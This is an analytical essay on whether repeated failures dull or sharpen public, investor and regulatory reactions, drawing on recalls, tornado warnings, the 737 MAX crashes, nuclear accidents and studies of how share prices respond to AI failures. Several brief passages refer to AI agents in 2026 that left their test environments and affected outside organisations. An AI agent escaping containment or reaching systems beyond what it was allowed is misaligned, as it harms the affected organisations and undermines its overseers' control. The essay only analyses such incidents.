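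Response rates also vary too much between products for fatigue to be the main explanation. In 2009 owners brought in 73% of recalled vehicles but only 45% of recalled child car seats, according to Marler Clark's reprint. The rate was about 30% for everyday goods and about 60% for costly appliances and products with potentially lethal defects, such as diving equipment. The same people were hearing about all these recalls, so the total number of recalls cannot explain why they responded to some more than others.

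The cost and effort of responding explain much of the difference. Few people will post back a two-dollar product. In a CPSC study of 97 recalls from the 1970s, which Heiden Associates summarise, recalls were likely to be very ineffective if the product cost less than two dollars or usually lasted less than two years.

Many owners also never find out. When a manufacturer of gas heater controls had to reach owners around 1980, 57% of those who heard only through the media checked their heaters, compared with 74% of those who also got a letter. Costco telephones members who have bought a recalled item, and in some cases 90% of them return it. If people had stopped listening to recalls, they would be unlikely to respond so well to a phone call.

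### The record for cars

The longest recent series of recall completion rates comes from the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022. The completion rate is the share of recalled vehicles that were repaired, or inspected and found to need no repair, excluding those that were exported, scrapped or stolen. By the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available, the major manufacturers' completion rate was 61%. It ranged from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022.

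Steadily growing fatigue should have pushed the rate down over these years. The low point in 2015 also coincided with the enormous recalls of Takata airbags, which explain it better than fatigue does. Some of the affected cars were up to 20 years old, and replacement parts were scarce. Between 2010 and 2022, Mercedes-Benz completed only 12.2% of its Takata repairs but 70.2% of its other recall repairs.

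NHTSA's breakdown by vehicle age is less reassuring. Among recalls in which the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old, the completion rate fell from 88.9% for those issued in 2018 to 81.0% for those issued in 2022. So owners of fairly new cars, who usually respond best, were responding less. Fatigue could explain the decline and is worth investigating, but the pandemic disrupted garage visits and the supply of parts in the same years, and the types of defect may also have changed.

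NHTSA considered thirteen factors that might predict how many owners respond, including the size of the recall, the year it began, and whether its description mentioned fire or death. The three most useful were the manufacturer, the age of the oldest vehicle, and the delay before a remedy was available. About 80% of vehicles were fixed when owners could get a repair within 60 days, compared with about half when the delay was a year or more. NHTSA suggests that owners may become frustrated or apathetic when they find no remedy available. Their reaction would be closer to resignation than to numbness, because they were willing to act but the manufacturer had no repair to offer.

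None of the thirteen factors was the number of recall notices an owner had already received. That number is also absent from the predictors that Heiden Associates list from the two main quantitative studies of household products, a 1978 study by the CPSC and a 1988 study of about 100 recalls by the economists Dennis Murphy and Paul Rubin. Heiden Associates cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning once it is familiar, but that research concerns labels and safety messages in general. A report for the UK government also drew on research about warning labels because so little dealt with recalls.

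A direct test would compare owners of the same model with the same defect, some of whom had recently received a notice about an unrelated fault. If the owners who had received that earlier notice were less likely to bring the car in, that would be evidence of recall fatigue. Manufacturers could run this test because they know which vehicles they have repaired, but they send NHTSA only totals, so the agency could not.

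### What a recall costs the manufacturer

Even if recall fatigue were real, it would not show that manufacturers had less reason to make safe products. It might save them money in the short run, because fewer owners would bring their cars in for repair. If a million cars are recalled and each repair costs $100, the manufacturer pays $100 million if every owner turns up, but $61 million if 61% do. The main incentive to make safe products has to come from lost sales, lawsuits and falling share prices.

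The economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of how recalls affect share prices in 1985. They looked at drug and car recalls and found that shareholders lost considerably more than the direct cost of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the products. Competitors' shares fell as well. Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of a significant effect on the shares of either the manufacturer or its competitors.

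Both results concern the same recalls, so they differ because of how the researchers handled the data. As with data breaches, someone who compares an older estimate with a newer one could infer a decline that never happened.

The American toy recalls of 2007 provide better evidence about what happens when failures come in quick succession. Most of the recalls involved lead, and almost all the toys came from China. NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* describes research by Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman (final version published in 2012) on sales that Christmas season. The types of toy involved in recalls lost more sales than other types. But even manufacturers that had recalled nothing saw their sales of infant and preschool toys fall about 25% below those of earlier years.

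Parents were clearly still paying attention after months of recalls. A manufacturer that recalled one type of toy did not lose disproportionately more sales of its other types, which suggests that parents concluded a whole category of toys was unsafe. That was reasonable, since the recalls involved a practice common across the industry. But a single bad year cannot show whether parents would keep paying attention if the same thing happened every year.

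This kind of spillover has a mixed effect on the incentive to be safe. Suppose a toymaker with $100 million in Christmas sales would lose $25 million because of other companies' recalls, and $30 million if it also had a recall of its own. Testing its own paint more carefully protects only $5 million of sales. Preventing the whole wave of recalls would protect at least $25 million, but no company can do that alone. Each toymaker therefore has much more reason to want common standards than to be safer than its rivals. The outcry over the recalls led to new rules for everyone in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. If customers treat AI failures as a fault of the whole industry, careful developers may face the same problem.

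### False alarms about tornadoes

Recalls usually concern a real defect, even if most owners never come to harm. Tornado warnings are different, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop taking shelter because so many warnings come to nothing. They measure the problem with the false alarm ratio:

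false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + warnings followed by a tornado)

A person can respond less to unreliable warnings without being numb to them. Suppose a family would pay $10 to avoid spending half an hour in the cellar. When a tornado does form, sheltering is worth $100 to them on average, since most tornadoes miss any given house. If 75% of warnings are false, sheltering after a warning is worth 25% of $100, or $25, and the family should go to the cellar. If 95% are false, it is worth only $5, and they should stay upstairs. In this example, the value of sheltering after each warning depends on the share of warnings that are false, so ten times as many warnings with the same share would not change it.

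In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found evidence that false alarms increased casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

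The effect is large, but the study did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Official statistics also count a warning as false when nobody can confirm that a tornado occurred. Remote areas might therefore have a higher recorded false alarm ratio because there are fewer witnesses, and more deaths because journeys to hospital are longer. The statistical controls may not remove every difference of this kind.

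In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done during it. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. A rough calculation from the results suggests that raising the ratio by ten percentage points cuts the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. In a county where half the residents would have acted, that increase would lower the share to about 45%.

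People did not seem to know how often their local warnings were false. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. The ratio did not predict these ratings once other factors were taken into account. People may have learned from experience without being able to describe what they had learned, or the ratio may stand in for some other difference between counties. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

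A larger study found no cry-wolf effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 adults in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016. Neither the false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether the person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. The result for the number of warnings comes closer than any of the recall studies to testing whether frequency alone wears people down.

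Other research is just as divided. In research reviewed by Lim and colleagues, lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. Another study found that false alarms and tornadoes that forecasters missed both reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future tornadoes. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found that false alarms had no effect. False alarms probably make some people less careful about tornadoes, but the size of the effect is uncertain and it doesn't appear everywhere.

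### What an incident without damage teaches

People have reason to trust warnings less after a false alarm and more after a warning that is followed by real harm. Suppose someone has received four tornado warnings, one of which was followed by a tornado, so she gives the next warning a 25% chance of being right. Four more false alarms would lower that to one in eight, or 12.5%, while four more warnings followed by tornadoes would raise it to five in eight, or 62.5%. A run of AI failures that hurt people might still produce habituation, but it could not teach the public that warnings about AI are unfounded.

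Many of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 caused no known damage, and it is harder to say what people learn from those. Tornado warnings suggest that people may see them as false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as correct if a tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, even if it hurts nobody. But a family that took shelter and found its house untouched may still call the warning a false alarm.

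When an AI agent leaves its test environment but does no damage, the incident is like a tornado in an empty field. Specialists should treat it as a real failure, as with other near misses, but to everyone else it may look like a false alarm.

How a developer explains the incident may affect whether readers think the warning was justified. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a warning issued for good reason that did not come true, while 35% described one issued without good reason, and some of this second group mentioned mistakes or even lies. Readers have more reason to see a disclosure as the first kind if the developer explains how the agent got out and what it could have reached than if it only announces that an agent misbehaved.

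General predictions of disaster, some of which the OECD's monitor records as hazards, also differ from tornado warnings in having no deadline. A tornado warning expires at a stated time, after which everyone can see whether it was right. Nobody can show that a warning that AI might one day cause a catastrophe was false, but people may trust it less with each year that passes without one.

OpenAI's precautionary notices to organisations that its agents may have affected carry a more immediate risk that recipients will learn to discount warnings. A company that spends two days searching its records and finds nothing has good reason to treat the next notice as less urgent, just as the family has reason to stay upstairs when 95% of warnings are false. Sending fewer notices would avoid this but leave some real victims uninformed.

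To make recall notices more useful, Raymond had the Department of Agriculture name the shops and towns where the recalled meat had been on sale. Knowing that a company had recalled 500,000 pounds of beef in Nebraska did not help people check their own refrigerators. Williams reports that participants at a 2017 CPSC workshop suggested separating recalls for serious hazards from those for minor ones. An AI developer could similarly state which systems its agent touched, how serious the access was, and how confident the developer is that anything went wrong.

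## Accidents after which repetition strengthened the reaction

Sometimes the public and the authorities react more strongly to a second accident than to the first. Psychologists use the term sensitisation, the opposite of habituation, for a response that grows with repetition. The clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and again in Ethiopia in March 2019. The first crash barely interrupted Boeing's sales. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing went from a large annual profit to a loss.

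### Signal potential

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how much an accident alarms people. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, argued that people also treat an accident as a sign of what may come next. He described an accident as having high signal potential if it suggests that nobody properly understands or controls the technology. A train crash can kill many passengers and cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people are familiar with railways and know roughly how they fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country, because worse ones may follow.

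Slovic, a psychologist, used the example of Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation of the whole nuclear industry and stronger public opposition to it.

Signal potential is a reason to expect some repeated failures to alarm people more each time. One crash of a new aircraft may be bad luck, but a second, similar crash makes that explanation much harder to believe.

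### The two crashes of the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Anti-stall software had reacted to one faulty sensor by pushing the nose down dozens of times while the pilots fought to pull it up. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

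| | After the first crash | After the second crash |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing shares, first trading day | −6.6% | −5.3% |
| Orders | 203 aircraft of all models sold in December 2018 | 183 more cancellations than new orders for the 737 in 2019 |
| Regulators | New instructions for pilots | Worldwide grounding |
| Boeing's deliveries for the year | 806 (2018) | 380 (2019) |
| Boeing's net result for the year | $10.5 billion profit (2018) | $636 million loss (2019) |

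On the first day, investors reacted slightly less to the second crash than to the first, though neither figure isolates the effect of the crash. According to a market report reposted by the blog Climateer Invest (2018), new threats of tariffs on Chinese imports were also weighing on Boeing on the day of the first crash, and the S&P 500 lost 0.7%. Business Insider's *Boeing shares sell-off after 737 Max 8 plane crashes into the sea* noted that Boeing's fall wiped out most of the gains from strong results the week before. The second crash came after a steep rise in the shares, to a record $446 according to The East African's *Boeing shares down 10 percent after second 737 MAX crash* (2019). CBS News put the rise since Christmas Eve at 44% and suggested that it may have exaggerated the sell-off. The Columbian reports that on the Monday after the second crash, the shares were down more than 13%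 at one point but closed 5.3% lower.

The difference between the crashes appeared on the second trading day after the later one, when Boeing lost another 6.1% as the European Union and India suspended MAX flights. The two-day fall reached 11% and erased almost $27 billion of market value. Katz, Jasper and Johnsson (2019), in *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade*, describe a drop larger than any after the first crash. An event study limited to the first trading day would have found a hint of habituation, even though this is the best-known case of repetition strengthening the reaction.

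Regulators accounted for most of the difference between the reactions to the two MAX crashes. After the first, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the faulty sensor readings, and the MAX kept flying. After the second, China, Indonesia and Ethiopia grounded the aircraft within a day or so because the crashes looked alike, before anyone had established a common cause. The FAA still expressed confidence in the aircraft and said there was no evidence so far to link the crashes. An analyst in London told Katz and colleagues that he was watching "almost a rebellion against the FAA". The United States gave in and grounded the MAX on March 13.

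Airlines were slower to abandon the MAX than regulators were to ban it. Boeing (2019) reported 893 net orders for 2018, including the 203 in December, although airlines had probably negotiated many of those before the Lion Air crash. A little over a week after the second crash, the Indonesian airline Garuda cancelled 49 MAX 8s worth about $5 billion because prospective passengers were asking about the plane, according to Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model*. GeekWire gives Boeing's net orders for 2019 as −87, the first negative total in at least 20 years. But the 737 lost a net 183 orders, less than 4% of the 5,000 or more that the MAX had won by the end of 2018. Boeing took orders for 30 MAXs at the Dubai Air Show in late 2019, while the aircraft was still grounded. Airbus, the only other large manufacturer, had a waiting list of several years, so most airlines could not switch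 quickly.

The grounding was very expensive. Boeing's revenue fell from $101.1 billion in 2018 to $76.6 billion in 2019, and its debt roughly doubled to $27.3 billion (Boeing, 2020). By January 2020, the grounding was expected to cost nearly $19 billion, more than double the first estimate, according to *Boeing slumps to first annual loss in two decades* (Chapple, 2020). U.S. airlines could not fly the MAX again until the FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. In May 2025, more than six years after the second crash, Boeing reached a deal with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution for allegedly misleading regulators about the aircraft. The deal included $445 million for the victims' families (Fortune, 2025). The same article describes a recovering share price and more than 300 new orders that month, so investors and airlines had largely returned while Boeing still faced legal costs.

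Some airlines that depended on Boeing suffered too. Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021), in *Guilt through association*, estimated how airline shares moved in the 20 days after each crash. They report sharp reactions to the second crash at Ryanair, Shandong Airlines, Southwest and TUI, which all flew only Boeings. However, of the eight all-Boeing airlines, only four show a clearer loss after the second crash, while Aeroméxico, Jeju Air and TUI have larger estimated losses after the first. The estimated loss for Southwest after the second crash is almost 2% a day, which would add up to a third of the company's value in 20 days and is hard to believe for an airline that had received 31 MAXs in a fleet of about 735.

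### Why a second crash can teach more than the first

In the learning model described earlier, each new incident moves investors less than the last, because they are estimating a rate and already have some data. The result changes if they are instead choosing between two explanations, such as bad luck and a dangerous flaw in the aircraft.

Suppose investors start with a 1% belief that a new aircraft has a flaw. A flawed design has a 20% chance of crashing within a few months, and a sound one has a 1% chance. Each crash is then 20 times as likely if the flaw exists, so it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 20:

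- before any crash, the odds are 1 to 99, or 1%
- after the first, 20 to 99, or about 17%
- after the second, 400 to 99, or about 80%
- after the third, 8,000 to 99, or about 99%

If the flaw would cost the manufacturer $20 billion, the first crash takes about $3.2 billion off its value, the second $12.7 billion and the third $3.7 billion. The loss roughly quadruples at the second crash even though investors care exactly as much about safety as before. By the third crash they are nearly certain the flaw exists, and the reaction shrinks again. Investors who seem sensitised or numbed by repeated accidents may therefore just be learning whether the flaw exists.

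This only works if the accidents resemble each other. A second crash caused by a bomb would be equally likely with either kind of aircraft, so it would not change the odds. Repeat data breaches, which cost companies less than first ones, probably seldom revealed such a hidden flaw, because investors already knew that large companies get hacked.

### Nuclear power from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

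Nuclear power has had three accidents that almost everyone heard about. The first was at Three Mile Island. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan.

CBS News polls asked Americans whether they approved of building more nuclear plants. Approval fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% soon after Three Mile Island, and was down to 34% after Chernobyl. It recovered to 57% by 2008, then fell to 43% just after Fukushima. The relative drops were 33%, 26% and 25%.

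So Americans were still reacting to nuclear accidents 32 years after the first, but there is no sign that the reaction grew. The comparison is rough, because seven years passed between the 1979 poll and the one after Chernobyl, and opinion could have moved for other reasons. Gallup asks a milder question, whether people favour nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity. It found 57% in favour in early March 2011, days before Fukushima, and the same share a year later. Either the accident did not affect answers to this question or the effect had disappeared by then.

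American support for nuclear power fell to 44% in 2016 without any new accident, then rose to 61% by 2025, close to Gallup's record. In Japan, where the government had shut every reactor after Fukushima, an Asahi newspaper poll in February 2023 found 51% in favour of restarting them, the first majority since the disaster.

Germany's experience matters more for whether pressure lasts, because it shows that a law passed in response to public alarm can still take effect after the alarm fades. The government closed eight reactors in 2011, within months of Fukushima, and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months later than the 2011 law required. The public had changed its mind by then, and in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said the decision to close the plants was wrong.

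Investors also treated these accidents as news about nuclear technology, not only about one plant. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) found that utilities with nuclear plants lost more than other utilities, even though the accident was at another company's reactor. Fields and Janjigian found a similar result for American utilities after Chernobyl, although none of them operated that Soviet type of reactor. After Fukushima, Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) found significant losses for nuclear utilities in Japan, Germany and France but none in the United States. The German government had ordered its oldest reactors to shut temporarily within days of the accident, so investors there had an obvious reason to sell. American reactors kept running, but a uniform fear of nuclear power would have hurt American shares too.

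### What fault does to the cost of a crash

Most airline crashes produce a much weaker reaction than the 737 MAX crashes did. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) note that insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, but not the loss of passengers who switch airlines. If passengers avoid unsafe airlines, the risk of losing them gives airlines a reason to be careful. They found little or no fall in demand after crashes that happened before the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, and only weak signs of a fall after later ones. The airlines' shares fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall was quite small compared with the crash's total cost to society.

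Their average combines crashes that the airline caused with crashes that it could not have prevented. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney separated the two and found that shares fell significantly only when the airline was at fault. General gloom about air disasters would not by itself explain this difference.

Manufacturers show the same pattern. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) reviews research in which aircraft makers' shares dropped by about 0.5% soon after a crash. The shares kept drifting down for weeks if there was a possible link to the manufacturer, and otherwise rebounded. Another study it cites covered 138 accidents involving American carriers from 1962 to 2003. The airlines' shares fell by 2.8% on average and the manufacturers' by 0.8%, far less than Boeing's 11% in two days.

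Cró and colleagues then examined eight events in the first half of 2024, when Boeing had a new series of safety problems. In January, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The other events included a cargo door found open after landing, broken landing gear and a critical report by accident investigators. Although nobody died in any of these events, Boeing's shares fell significantly around their dates, while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Investors evidently blamed Boeing and thought its rivals could gain. The toy recalls of 2007, by contrast, had also hurt toymakers that recalled nothing.

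The 2024 results show that Boeing's shareholders still reacted to incidents five years after the MAX crashes, but the average across eight events cannot show whether they reacted more strongly to the last than to the first. Three of the events fell on consecutive trading days, March 7, 8 and 11. The study's shortest window runs from the day before an event to the day after, so March 8 counts towards all three, and a fall in Boeing's shares on that day alone could look like a reaction to each of them.

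### The conditions, and two crashes that did not fit

The two MAX crashes seemed to share a cause, the fault seemed to lie with one company, and the harm was obvious, with hundreds of people dead. Airbus sold a similar aircraft, and regulators could ground the MAX. Each of these factors could plausibly have strengthened the reaction to the second crash, but some mattered more than others.

Visible victims are probably not essential. Three Mile Island had none, and neither did Boeing's incidents in 2024. A substitute helps customers punish a company, but Boeing lost billions even though few airlines could switch to Airbus quickly. Regulators' power to stop use looks more important. Many passengers might have forgotten their fear of the 737 MAX by the summer, but regulators barred American airlines from flying it for 20 months.

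An older pair of crashes is a better test of this list. In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. Investigators eventually concluded that a jammed valve had probably made the rudder swing opposite to the pilots' command in both crashes. So the crashes shared a cause in Boeing's design. There were many victims, Airbus was selling a competing aircraft, and the FAA had the same power to ground planes as it did in 2019, but it never grounded the 737. The investigators did not publish their finding on the second crash until 1999, and the FAA ordered a redesigned rudder system in 2002.

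The different responses are better explained by how surprising the crashes were than by the lack of a known cause in 1994. Nobody had established a common cause in March 2019 either, when most of the world grounded the MAX. Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 MAXs, and the two crashes came within five months of each other, a rate of roughly one per 1,000 aircraft-months. In the 1990s airlines were flying more than 2,000 older 737s, and the two crashes were three and a half years apart, a rate of roughly one per 42,000 aircraft-months. The older 737 also had more than two decades of service behind it, so two unexplained crashes were much weaker evidence of a bad design.

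The first condition should therefore be stricter, requiring that accidents be similar and also too frequent, given how much people use the product, to be easily explained by chance. Outsiders could judge this for airliners because deliveries and crashes are public, but they seldom can for AI agents. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI often looked alike, yet few people outside the company knew how many runs had gone well. OpenAI also decided for itself when to pause training, whereas Boeing could not decide when the MAX would fly again.

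### How famous cases mislead

The MAX and Three Mile Island are famous because they drew such strong reactions, so anyone who collects examples from memory will find mostly cases like these. Suppose 100 products each have two similar accidents, and the second draws a weaker reaction in 70 cases and a stronger one in 30. If journalists and historians write mainly about the ten strongest reactions, and all ten come from the 30, readers will conclude that repetition nearly always makes people angrier. The 737 rudder crashes are much less well known than the MAX crashes, partly because they led to no grounding.

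The same selection affects the list of conditions. Investigators look hardest for a shared cause when the public demands an answer, so a strong reaction can lead to the discovery of a shared cause as well as result from it. Conditions drawn from a few dramatic cases will also fit those cases.

Studies that include every crash in a period, such as the study of 138 accidents, avoid this problem because they don't select cases by the reaction. The average losses they find are far smaller than Boeing's in 2019. But they do not separate a model's second crash from its first. A fairer test would take every pair of fatal crashes involving the same aircraft model within, say, two years, and record how similar the crashes looked at the time before comparing the reactions. If signal potential explains the reaction to the MAX crashes, similar pairs should produce a larger second reaction than dissimilar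 ones. If repetition weakens reactions regardless of what the accidents reveal, the second reaction should be smaller than the first in both groups.

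## How investors and customers have reacted to AI failures

Companies' share prices tend to fall when their AI systems fail. One study found larger falls in more recent years, whereas the falls would be expected to shrink if investors were getting used to failures. But several things other than a change in investors' attitudes could explain that trend. Customers seem to have reacted much less. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the break-in at Hugging Face became public early in the third.

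### Share prices after an AI failure

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. On average, the failures lowered the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, as they did after data breaches, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Accuracy failures lowered value the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures, in that order.

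The order matters for safety because an inaccurate product loses sales, whereas an unfair one mostly harms outsiders, such as job applicants whom a screening program wrongly rejects. If the order is right, investors push companies harder to make AI work than to keep it from doing harm. However, 120 failures split among four types is only about 30 per type. If losses typically vary by 4 percentage points between failures, the average losses for two types would have to differ by about 2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

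The growing reaction suggests that investors had not become numb to AI failures, but it doesn't prove that they had come to care more about them. The mix of failures may have changed, as it may have with data breaches. If accuracy failures, which cause the largest losses, became a larger share of the total, the average loss would have risen even if investors' attitudes hadn't changed. This is plausible because chatbots spread quickly after 2022 and can be wrong about almost anything. The mix of companies may also have changed as AI spread from large technology companies to smaller firms, whose shares react more strongly. Recent failures may also have been more serious, or have happened when markets were more volatile.

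Perhaps the most likely explanation is that AI had come to matter more to the companies' value. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. A similar mistake five years earlier would hardly have moved the share price.

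Finding out whether investors' attitudes changed would require comparing similar failures at similar companies and accounting for how much of each company's value depended on AI. Without such a comparison, the trend is modest evidence that investors had not become less sensitive to AI failures by 2024. It doesn't show whether investors react less to a company's fifth failure than to its first, a pattern that was the clearest sign of a weakening reaction in the data on breaches. All 120 failures happened before the agent incidents of 2026.

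In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report a far larger effect, an average loss of 21.04% at five American companies. That is almost twice Boeing's loss in the two days after the second 737 MAX crash. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck found that the average reaction to news about a European company's AI plans was a return of −0.176% over three days, less than a hundredth of the 21.04% loss.

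With only five companies, one or two large losses can account for most of the average. If three companies lost 2% and the other two lost half their value, the average loss would be about 21%. A bank that loses half its value in a short time usually has more serious problems than a faulty algorithm. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without them, but this may be because struggling companies have more incidents.

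McLemore and Mihov provide better evidence that AI can cost banks money. They found that American banking groups that invested more in AI had larger operational losses from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. The effect was stronger at banks with weak risk management. These losses give a bank a reason to manage its AI carefully even if its shareholders never hear about a particular failure.

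### When AI news moves the benchmark

Event studies assume that the news they study did not move the benchmark, such as an index of technology shares. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, warn that AI news often breaks this assumption. For example, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in early February 2026 after Anthropic released a tool that reviews legal documents. The 31 companies sampled in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) also reacted unevenly to AI news later that month.

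If an incident also moves competitors' shares, measuring a developer's loss against theirs can overstate or understate the damage. Suppose an incident takes 4% off an AI developer's shares on a day with no other news, and the shares normally move one for one with an index of its competitors. If investors expect the competitors to win the developer's customers, the index might rise 1%. The abnormal return would be −4% − 1% = −5%, which overstates the damage. AMD's shares rose in this way in July 2020, when its rival Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips.

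If investors instead fear new rules for the whole industry, the index might fall 3%, and the abnormal return would be only −1%. Researchers could easily mistake this error for investor fatigue. If investors increasingly blamed each failure on the industry, competitors' shares would fall alongside the developer's, and abnormal returns would shrink even as total losses grew. Johannesson and colleagues suggest checking the result by removing affected competitors from the index, comparing the shares with the wider market alone, or examining price movements within the day.

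Event studies also miss the ongoing penalty that investors impose on a risky company between incidents. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. The paper sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk, published from 2016 to 2025, by kind of risk and estimates how each share moves with the amount of news about each kind. One kind was mostly news about AI governance and regulation, and heavy coverage usually meant that policy was becoming clearer. Shares that moved most closely with this news returned about 0.5% a month more than those that moved least with it, after adjustment for other known influences.

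Investors want a higher return for holding shares that do badly when AI policy is uncertain. A company whose shares they see this way has to offer them about 6% a year more when it raises money, and that cost lasts much longer than a bad day on the stock market. But investors did not demand this premium for every kind of AI risk. The premium also depends on a company's exposure to policy, not on its safety record, so a careful company in the same business might pay it too.

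### What companies tell their shareholders

American companies must tell shareholders about events that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined how often companies mention AI incidents in the official reports where they make these disclosures. They began with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026. They excluded those involving private companies, such as OpenAI, and those they could not confidently match to a company listed in the United States. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

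For each incident, the researchers searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, in the following 12 months.

| Strongest mention in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or official action that followed from it | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or the same kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
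| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies, found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the warnings were generic. Chincholikar and Chawla also found vague language. Of the 278 incidents that had only general language, just 84 had language covering both the technology and the kind of harm involved. Shareholders could learn from such a filing that chatbots sometimes spread falsehoods, but not that the company's own chatbot had done so.

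Most of the seven incidents that did appear had led to large costs or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors (GM) reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company. Most of the others surfaced through lawsuits or investigations. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 generative AI errors.

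Chincholikar and Chawla caution that the database relies on press coverage and that they did not search earnings calls, press releases or company websites, where some of the incidents may have appeared. They also did not judge whether the law required a company to report any particular incident, or check whether the general warnings were older than the incidents they seemed to describe.

The count of seven is also slightly uncertain. A second reader placed each of the three incidents in the table's second row in a different category, so the total could be as low as five. The researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed cases, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Two of the 42 severe incidents appeared in filings, compared with four of the 215 least serious ones. With so few cases, the researchers were unlikely to detect any effect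 of severity. They also found no sign that reporting had become more common over the years.

These reports are rare partly because some of the companies are so large. Accountants often start by treating an amount as important if it exceeds 5% of a company's pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $100 billion a year, that is $5 billion, and very few AI incidents cost that much. But even without the five companies that had the most incidents, 49 of the remaining 53 incidents went unreported. Most of these failures probably cost the companies too little to matter to shareholders, however much they harmed the public. This was as true of early incidents as of later ones, so fatigue isn't needed to explain why reports are rare.

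### Why Cruise closed and Tesla carried on

Of GM's 14 incidents in the sample, three appeared in filings, out of seven that did so overall. Tesla had 36 incidents, and only one appeared in its filings, in its account of government investigations.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise took its robotaxis off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

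By December 2023, drivers using Tesla's Autopilot had been in hundreds of crashes, some of them fatal. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States that month, but the remedy was a software update sent over the internet. The company kept selling the cars and promoting their driving software.

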